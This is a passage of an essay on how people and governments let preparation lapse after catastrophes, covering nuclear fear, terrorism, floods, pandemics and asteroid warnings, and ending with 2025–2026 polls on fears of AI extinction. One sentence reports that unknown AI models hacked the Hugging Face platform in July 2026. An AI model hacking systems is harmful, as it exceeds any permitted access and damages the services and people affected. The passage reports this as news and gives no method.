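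Moore and colleagues estimated from these patterns that people judge whether weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years ago, with the most recent of those years counting most. This short memory can hide a large change. A place that warms by 0.05°C a year will be 2.5°C warmer after fifty years, but never more than about 0.25°C warmer than it was five years before. The researchers applied their estimate to high-emissions climate projections and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

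They also scored the mood of messages that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse during unusual cold and unusual humid heat, even after five to ten years of such weather. People had stopped remarking on the temperature, but it bothered them as much as before. This is the best evidence that a changed standard and emotional adjustment are separate, but it has limits. Twitter users are not typical Americans, the estimates for heat are less precise than those for cold, and people who no longer mention the weather may still believe that the climate is changing.

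### The atomic bomb before 1945

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Physicists already knew that atoms held enormous energy, but most of the leading ones doubted that anyone could release it on a useful scale. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The following year Albert Einstein compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds.

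Physicists who doubted that atoms could supply useful energy had a good reason. Experimenters could break up atoms by firing particles at them, and some hits gave out more energy than the particle had carried. But so few particles hit a nucleus that the whole process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power. Szilard realised that if an atom absorbed one neutron and gave out two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would spread by itself. Nobody knew of an element that did this. The evidence favoured Rutherford's view over Szilard's until the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium.

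In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Rabi was right under the cost-loss rule, because more experiments would cost little and the possible loss was enormous. Niels Bohr thought that separating enough of the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb would take the resources of an entire country. He was nearly right about the difficulty, but the American government, soon at war, spent $2 billion on a project that employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction.

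The public had no warning to dismiss because the atomic bomb was developed in secret. Most people first heard of it when President Harry Truman announced that the United States had used it on Hiroshima.

### Fear and indifference after Hiroshima

Boyer's *Fallout* (1998) collects what Americans wrote and broadcast in the days after 6 August 1945. A St. Louis newspaper warned that science might have left a ruined earth "to the ants". Patricia Munk, who had just come home from hospital with her second son, wrote that her children would spend their lives as if on "a keg of dynamite". Businesses also quickly began using the bomb to sell things. By 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 companies with "atomic" in their names, including the Atomic Undergarment Company, and a cereal maker was offering children an "Atomic 'Bomb' Ring" for 15 cents and a box top.

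Opinion polls showed less alarm than the letters and editorials. In October 1945, when pollsters asked Americans to name the most important problem of the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb. Cornell University and the Social Science Research Council surveyed the public more thoroughly in June and August 1946, once before and once after the United States tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of warships at Bikini atoll in the Pacific.

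Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of people had heard of the atomic bomb. Many were surprised that the Bikini tests had not destroyed more ships, but they still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon. Half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter said they were worried. Only about one in seven of the unworried argued that the bomb was no threat, for instance because only the United States had it. Most said that there was no use worrying about something they could not help, that it was a job for the government, or that they were too busy.

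People also failed to use what they knew. Most of those who gave an opinion expected other countries to have the bomb fairly soon, yet many of them argued that the bomb would keep the peace because other countries would be afraid of the United States. They resemble the Norwegians who accepted that the climate was warming but did not plan for it.

These surveys make it doubtful that a frightened public gradually calmed down. Boyer's sources were mostly journalists, ministers and people who felt moved to write. Some of the unworried half may never have been much afraid. Eberhart thought a threatening incident would end their calm.

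Atomic scientists who wanted international control of the bomb tried to keep the public frightened. A 1947 magazine article, typical of the material that supported their campaign, imagined an atomic attack on New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing. The plan for international control failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. When Truman approved work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. In a 1951 Gallup survey, 67% of Americans said that in an all-out war with Russia the United States should drop an atomic bomb first. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the campaigning scientists, concluded that they had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind hatred". Boyer agrees that the campaign helped to produce support for more bombs. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Soviet test and the Korean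 War, which would have increased that support anyway. In either case, many Americans came to accept the bomb because they were afraid and thought it would protect them.

### Why nuclear fear came back

Public alarm rose again in the 1950s, when radioactive material from hydrogen bomb tests began to appear in wheat and milk. According to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. A student peace organisation whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates dissolved in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

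Between those two polls, in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The United States carried out more tests in the next five years than in the previous five, but they produced no visible mushroom clouds. Boyer quotes Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control in 1946, on how time "habituates us to existing conditions which, by familiarity, seem less and less threatening".

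Habit cannot fully explain why fear of nuclear war faded, because the fear came back. Boyer raises the same objection to Robert Jay Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. If the thought of extinction numbs people, it should have done so in 1959 as much as in 1969. He therefore looks for causes that changed. Relations with Moscow improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts had made nuclear strategy hard for outsiders to follow, and the theory of deterrence implied that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. The Vietnam War also took up the peace movement's energy. In 1969, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2% listed nuclear war. In the early 1980s fear rose for a third time, and a large campaign called for both sides to stop building nuclear weapons.

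People's beliefs about nuclear war changed much less than the attention they paid to it, and they did not forget Hiroshima. In 1985 Boyer guessed that most Americans over fifty could still say at once where they had been when they heard about the bombing.

### Terrorism after 2001

Gallup has often asked Americans how worried they are that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism. About 58% were very or somewhat worried on the day of the September 2001 attacks, and about 35% were by the end of November. The figure then fluctuated for two decades, reaching about 51% in December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, and about 36% in 2021. Most of the fall in worry took less than three months, and the remaining worry lasted for twenty years. The increase in insurance coverage after a flood, by contrast, fades slowly but almost completely. Worry about terrorism may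 have persisted because new attacks kept reminding people of it, or because about a third of the public may say they are worried whenever a pollster asks about something terrible.

How much public concern a poll finds depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any, 46% said terrorism in October 2001, but only a few per cent did in the early 2010s. When the Pew Research Center asked whether defending the country against terrorism should be a top priority, 83% said yes in January 2002 and more than 70% still did in January 2018. In later years, few people raised terrorism unprompted, but most still wanted the government to guard against it.

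Airport security shows how a government can keep guarding against a threat after the public has stopped thinking about it. Downs expected agencies to outlive the alarm that created them, and the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress set up in November 2001, has done so. It added rules after each new plot. A man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoe in December 2001, and from 2006 all passengers had to take off their shoes. Also in 2006, British police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives, and airports banned all but small containers of liquid. The United States dropped the shoe rule only in July 2025.

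Travellers got used to the rules, and even those with a weak justification became difficult to remove. In 2013 the TSA proposed to allow small pocketknives, on the grounds that they could not bring down an aircraft with a locked cockpit. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency withdrew the proposal within three months. In 2015 the press reported that government testers had got forbidden items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers went on queueing as before. Americans born in September 2001 turned 25 in 2026, so many passengers have never flown under any other rules and, like the newcomers in a flooded town, did not have to adjust.

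### When adjustment is reasonable

People need fear to persuade them to take a precaution, but they may not need it afterwards. A seat belt protects a driver who fastens it out of habit as well as one who fastens it out of fear. Constant fear can also do harm, as it did in late 2001, when some Americans drove instead of flying, which is more dangerous. It is reasonable to stop being afraid when the danger has fallen, or when something other than fear guards against it.

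People had some reason to worry less about nuclear war in the 1960s. Boyer argues that fear of nuclear weapons depends both on the size of the arsenals and on how likely people think governments are to use them. After 1963 the arsenals grew more destructive, but war did become less likely, so he grants that the calm had "a certain rational basis". But he also thinks treaties that did not stop the arms race led people to believe the danger was shrinking more than it was.

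Gallagher assumes that the yearly chance of a flood stayed the same, as the official maps also imply. If so, a household that bought insurance after a flood and later dropped it, with nothing else changed, was wrong either to buy it or to drop it. It is less clear which. Most homeowners pay 30–40% more in premiums than their expected losses, so a rich household might sensibly go without insurance. For a family whose savings are in the house, dropping the policy is probably the mistake.

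The people who told interviewers in 1946 that worrying about the bomb was useless had a point, since one person could do nothing about it. But if everyone reasons this way, politicians hear no demand for measures that might reduce the danger. One-third of the people surveyed could not say what the United Nations was for, although the government was proposing that it control atomic energy. Similarly, people who get used to unusual heat may be less likely to ask anyone to do something about it, even though their mood in the heat is as bad as ever.

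### Changes that lasted

Some responses to catastrophe last. In communities with shrinking populations, insurance stayed near its post-flood level for years. Airlines still lock the reinforced cockpit doors they fitted after September 2001, and passengers no longer assume that a hijacker wants to land and negotiate. Passengers on the fourth hijacked plane dropped that assumption during the flight, after relatives told them by telephone about the World Trade Center. Three months later, passengers and crew on another flight overpowered a man with explosives in his shoe. A lasting precaution can also create a new danger. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

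The United States, Russia and Britain have not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the 1963 treaty that banned such tests, although most people stopped worrying about fallout in milk long ago. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some political scientists attribute this to a taboo that has grown stronger over time, and others to fear of retaliation. Public feeling may have little to do with this restraint. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, more than half of the American respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

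## Why preparation lapses and what sustains it

A reinforced cockpit door needs little attention once fitted, but most precautions need money every year because masks expire, trained staff leave and levees wear down. Officials have to keep funding them through long periods without a disaster, and they are more likely to do so if somebody rewards them for it.

### What voters reward

Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters in the United States caused an average of $16.5 billion in property and crop damage a year. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters encourage this imbalance. They combined records of spending and damage in the country's 3,141 counties with the results of the five presidential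 elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties cannot explain their results, and they also allowed for national swings.

If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Direct payments to individuals were the only relief that won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, did not, so voters may have been rewarding money they received themselves rather than relief in general.

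Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure is that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars of later damage. They estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within one cycle. The benefits continue into later cycles, and the total comes to about $15 if the projects wear out at 6% a year and future savings are discounted at 4% a year.

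The standard error in the paper implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for this estimate. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar might achieve less if governments already pay for the most urgent projects. But even $3 would justify spending more than $195 million a year.

Alarm about one danger can also take money from preparing for another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, the last one before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Spending apparently fell because the government had turned its attention to terrorism.

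Voters remember disaster relief for a while. After severe floods in Germany in 2002, the government's response raised its vote share by 7 percentage points in the affected areas, according to *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude*. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005 and none in 2009. A politician who builds a levee may have to wait longer than those seven years for it to hold back a flood.

Voters may nevertheless want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked which should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention raised support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums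 on disaster prevention held between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, about the usual rate for referendums.

Both findings can be true. The survey told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on television and seldom hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues think a lack of publicity explains why voters don't reward prevention, and they cite research showing that state legislators underestimate their constituents' interest in it. But support for prevention may be less durable than support for relief. When Gilens and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, support for more spending had fallen 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 points for relief, although most people still put prevention first.

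Information seems to do more than experience of a disaster to make people willing to prepare. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through a natural disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. Respondents' answers did change when they learned how well a measure worked and what it cost. Direct benefits may help too. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages, a form of prevention families could see at home.

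### Pandemics before 2020

Past pandemics give a rough idea of how often to expect them, since influenza alone caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Experts repeatedly warned of another, and governments sometimes believed them enough to fund preparation. After a strain of bird flu began killing people in Asia, the US Congress provided about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006 to prepare for pandemic influenza. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, criticised a cycle of "panic and neglect" and warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

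Governments had also rehearsed for pandemics. In October 2016 about 950 British officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans were not good enough to cope with one. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with eight of the 22 lessons they drew. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. In 2019 an American exercise, Crimson Contagion, simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans, and participants ran into shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. In October of that year Johns Hopkins University held an exercise about a new coronavirus.

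Officials had imagined a pandemic in some detail and mostly agreed that the danger was real, but they let preparations lapse. American federal grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, before allowing for inflation. The government gave out about 85 million protective masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the United States paid for work on disease detection in 49 countries. By 2018 the money was running out and officials planned to withdraw from 39 of them, although Congress later provided some funds. The White House dissolved its global health security office that year and gave its duties to other staff. PREDICT, a programme that searched animals for unknown viruses, ended in 2019 after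 ten years.

It is harder to show how many lives this money would have saved. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their plans and laboratories, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best prepared. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths than many countries with lower scores. Either the index measured the wrong things, or good plans helped little when leaders were slow to use them.

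Some earlier preparation helped against Covid-19. From studying the related coronaviruses SARS and MERS, scientists already knew which protein a vaccine should copy and how to keep it in the right shape. A volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence. South Korea had changed its law after MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By early March 2020 it was testing more than 10,000 people a day.

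### What remained of the alarm by 2026

The WHO estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments responded by setting up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, strengthening the international rules on reporting outbreaks, and negotiating a treaty. Countries adopted the treaty on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as the first legally binding instrument of its kind. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that 124 countries had voted for it in committee the day before, with 11 abstaining and none against. The United States, which had announced it was leaving the WHO, took no part.

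The treaty is not in force because the negotiators left one of the hardest questions to an annex, and nobody can sign until the annex is finished. Countries where new diseases appear want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from their samples. Countries with large drug industries want samples quickly and are wary of binding promises in return. In May 2026 the members gave themselves up to another year, according to WHO. The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) quoted its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who called the next pandemic "a matter of when, not if". By September one of the treaty's architects was warning against further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, members were still negotiating and aimed to finish by May 2027, more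 than seven years after the first cases of COVID-19, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Governments have been readier to agree on general statements. In October 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). In the draft, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), the heads of government acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared". A month before the vote, Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that many of them had little appetite for the subject.

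The Pandemic Fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, according to Fletcher (2026), in *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare properly, so the award covers less than 5% of one year's need. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost as much as the award.

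Some advocates have stopped appealing to memories of COVID-19. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies have an interest in selling to defence ministries, but armies do keep their budgets through years of peace, and few people think a quiet decade proves an army useless. The disadvantage is that a government that regards vaccines as weapons may be less willing to share them, and sharing is what the dispute over the annex is about.

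Familiar diseases are neglected too. Scientists have known about mpox since 1958, and vaccines against it existed before it spread around the world in 2022. Most of the earlier victims lived in poor parts of Africa, and governments elsewhere took notice only when the disease reached their own citizens. In a report on mpox, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called a health emergency "a sign of failure" and argued that governments should start to control outbreaks before an emergency is declared, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026).

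### Asteroids: a programme without a disaster

In the early 1990s, astronomers who worried about asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". Congress had asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1992 a group led by the astronomer David Morrison published the *Spaceguard Survey*. It proposed six telescopes to find most near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An impact by one of these could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Congress did not pay for them, partly because people joked about the risk. Another reason was that weapons scientists were proposing at the same time to defend the Earth with nuclear explosives, and critics suspected them of looking for new work after the Cold War.

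In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some of them about as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, so telescopes around the world were watching. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids and comets that might threaten the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years. It met the target by about 2011, and none of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

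Scientists learned little about the odds of an impact on Earth from the impacts on Jupiter, because Jupiter is far larger and pulls in many more comets. But the impacts helped everyone else picture such a collision. They acted as a focusing event that harmed nobody, and a group with a costed plan already existed, as with Birkland's earthquake experts. Funding stayed modest until the 2010s, when NASA's annual spending on the impact danger rose from a few million dollars to more than $150 million. Part of the increase followed the explosion of a 20-metre asteroid over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, which injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, showing that deflection can work.

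The asteroid programme has also had lapses. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

The most serious test of the warning system so far was asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Space agencies and observatories had agreed years earlier that the observatories would issue a formal notice if the chance of impact by an object more than 10 metres wide reached 1%. If the object was also more than 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years, the agencies would begin to study missions to deflect it. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit in December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025, and the observatories issued the notice on 29 January. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to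 almost nothing within a week.

In a false alarm of this kind, the estimated chance of impact usually rises and then collapses. Early observations leave a long band of positions that an asteroid might occupy on the day it crosses the Earth's path. If every position in a band W kilometres long is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 12,756 ÷ W, since the Earth is 12,756 kilometres wide. A chance of 3.1% corresponds to a band of about 411,000 kilometres. New observations that halve the band raise the chance to 6.2% if the Earth is still inside it, and reduce it to zero if it is not. In about 97 of 100 such cases, the band eventually misses the Earth. The astronomers explained this in public while the number was still rising, so its fall did not look like a mistake. The alarm had taken up only some telescope time and a few meetings, because the rules did not require anyone to build a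 spacecraft at that stage.

Several things made asteroids easier to prepare for than pandemics. Craters and telescope counts provide a base rate, and anyone with the observations can check a predicted orbit. Nobody profits from asteroids, so nobody has a financial reason to oppose a survey, which costs less per year than one military aircraft. The search can also be completed, at least for the largest asteroids, while hospitals must always keep spare beds. A survey that finds no threatening asteroid still produces a list of asteroids, whereas a health department that prevents an outbreak has no visible result to report.

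### Imagining that the plan has failed

Stating a yearly risk as a risk over decades makes individuals more willing to protect themselves, but an organisation also needs to know which of its plans would fail. One way to find out is to suppose that a plan has already failed and explain why. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, asked people to explain events that were set in the past or the future and had certain or uncertain outcomes. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the outcome was certain. Setting the event in the past made little difference by itself.

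The psychologist Gary Klein developed this into an exercise called the premortem. Before a project starts, its leader announces that it has failed badly, and each team member writes down why. The 1989 experiments compared how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons proved right. In his popular account, Klein overstates the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes.

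In 2010 Klein and two colleagues, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins, had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with an influenza epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its advantages and drawbacks. Losing confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners usually do. The study does not show that the premortem led to better plans or fewer disasters. But the exercise takes less than an hour, so it could be worth doing even if it only occasionally reveals a serious fault. It would also be a quick way to make imagination routine, as the 9/11 Commission wanted.

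### Exercises that somebody has to act on

An adversarial exercise gives an opponent the job of finding faults. In 2002 the American military staged a war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping and launched a surprise attack that sank 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. They had a reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things, but they were also free to set aside the weakness the exercise had found, as the British government was with most of the lessons from Cygnus.

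Bank regulators dealt with this problem better. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve calculated how the country's 19 largest bank holding companies would fare if the recession got worse. It found that ten were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion, published the results, and gave them six months to raise the money. Nearly all of them raised it from private investors. It helped that the crisis was already under way and that the regulators could give orders to the banks. People who test a government's own plans seldom have that power, so it helps if the rules for the exercise say who must respond to each finding and by when.

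### Compulsory insurance

People tend to let optional insurance lapse, as they do after floods, and one remedy is to make cover automatic. In New Zealand, anyone who insures a house against fire also gets public earthquake cover. When earthquakes destroyed much of Christchurch in 2010 and 2011, most of the damaged homes were insured. In California, where homeowners must decide to buy earthquake cover separately, only about one in eight has it. Part of the difference may come from price, but automatic cover also doesn't depend on people remembering past earthquakes.

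A legal requirement still needs enforcing. American lenders must make borrowers in high-risk flood zones buy flood insurance, yet a 2012 study of millions of policies by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that homeowners typically kept a policy for only two to four years. Insurance also pays for losses without preventing them, unless premiums are lower for people who reduce their risk. And it cannot cover a catastrophe large enough to destroy the insurers.

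### Responses fixed in advance

The notice about asteroid 2024 YR4 went out because its chance of impact had passed a preset threshold, so no official had to decide whether a warning would look foolish. With rules like this, the argument over when to act takes place in a calm period, before the people who would pay for the response know whether they will have to.

Funding that depends on preset conditions works only as well as those conditions. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of bonds to pay for the response to pandemics. Investors earned high interest and would lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. For COVID-19 the conditions included a wait of 12 weeks and evidence that cases were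 still increasing. Poor countries were promised about $196 million in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The investors had wanted conditions that were hard to dispute, but these took too long to meet in an outbreak that doubled every few days.

Bangladesh had better results with a simpler rule. In July 2020, when forecasts of severe flooding passed an agreed level, United Nations agencies sent about $53 each to thousands of poor households before the water peaked. Researchers led by Ashley Pople compared them with similar households that the payments had missed, mostly for administrative reasons. Households that got the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The payments were not randomly assigned, so unseen differences between the two groups may have contributed. Forecasters in Bangladesh have long records of floods on the same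 rivers, which makes it much easier to choose a sensible level for triggering payments. For a danger without precedent, a rule can at least fix in advance who will examine the evidence and when they must report.

### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy's remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to change how people think about time. People usually picture the future as a tree with many branches, a view he calls occurring time. On this view, a prevented disaster is a branch that history did not take. Dupuy thinks this makes disasters hard to fear, because people can always suppose they are on another branch.

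In his alternative, projected time, there is only one future. People act on the future they expect, and their actions produce it, so a forecast can hold only if it is still true after everyone has reacted to it. His example is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners published a projection of growth that firms wanted and found credible enough to invest in, and the investment helped make it come true.

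A forecast of disaster seems to break this loop. If people believe it and prevent the disaster, the forecast turns out to be false. Dupuy illustrates the difficulty with the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells his neighbours that he is grieving for them, because they will all die in tomorrow's flood. That evening they come to help him build the ark, so that his words will not come true.

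Dupuy proposes forecasting a disaster that people will prevent "barring an accident". The accident is part of the fixed future and has a small probability, ε, so prevention works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the disaster would have no place in the future, people would have nothing to fear, and prevention would stop. He regards the accident and its absence as parts of one future that is not fully determined, like superposed states in quantum mechanics, rather than as two separate branches.

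Much of Dupuy's practical advice does not depend on his metaphysics. Someone who believes that the future branches can also accept that a danger never quite disappears, so precautions must continue. The ordinary cost-loss rule likewise gives no reason to pay for protection against something with a probability of zero. But under that rule a smaller chance justifies less spending, while Dupuy seems to need any chance above zero to keep people vigilant. Experiments on rare losses suggest that a small chance will not do this, since people start to gamble after a few rounds without a loss.

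The most common objection is that people who think a disaster is certain may give up. Dupuy recognises this, so he leaves room for the accident and criticises the French writers who say that collapse is inevitable. The 1989 experiment gives him a little support, because treating an outcome as certain helped people explain it, though explaining a failure is different from working to stop it. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people, most of them about health. The messages changed attitudes and behaviour moderately, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. This suggests that people warned of a catastrophe also need to know how to prepare for it.

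Projected time also requires many people to share the same picture of the future, and some of them gain from the activities that cause the danger. Others, such as rich people who build bunkers, expect to escape it, and believing in a fixed catastrophe might lead them to build faster. Dupuy admits that his theory is not a blueprint for political action, and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued that this leaves readers free to hope for luck. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Childs is more hopeful that the theory could break the paralysis over climate change, but he cites no government or movement that has used it this way.

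## How warnings about AI were received before July 2026

Dupuy hoped that people who believed in a coming catastrophe would act to prevent it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

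Before July 2026, the danger from AI was still hypothetical to most people. That month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

### Belief without priority

The Argument also reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% ranked AI in their top two, about 2% of voters did both. This means that about 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of other voters. The difference is small, but because the published percentages are whole numbers, the real gap could be zero or several points wider.

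The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because voters who can name only two issues can fear extinction and still put the rent first, especially if they doubt that any politician could prevent extinction. As with terrorism, far more people agree that the risk is a priority when a pollster suggests it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When pollsters read it to 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed.

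YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are concerned that AI will end the human race. According to YouGov (2025), the share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in a poll of 1,112 adults on 27–30 June. If each poll had a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the difference was about 5.7 points, so the rise was only just larger than chance would explain. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 41% were. Anyone who fears this from AI should also fear it from technology in general, so this share should have been at least as high as the share concerned about AI. The polls therefore provide no evidence that fear of extinction grew between June 2025 and early 2026, although AI improved quickly.

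The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people answered both times. The Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains no question about extinction. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, but neither change was statistically significant. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. About half of the second-round answers came in between 7 and 19 July, so some people may already have heard about Hugging Face.

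People can see a data centre from the road, and it may raise their electricity bills. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters until they notice effects in their own lives. He found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already spread furthest.

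### Extinction as a campaign message

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been confiding in ChatGPT.

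Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with information that has no connection to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities.

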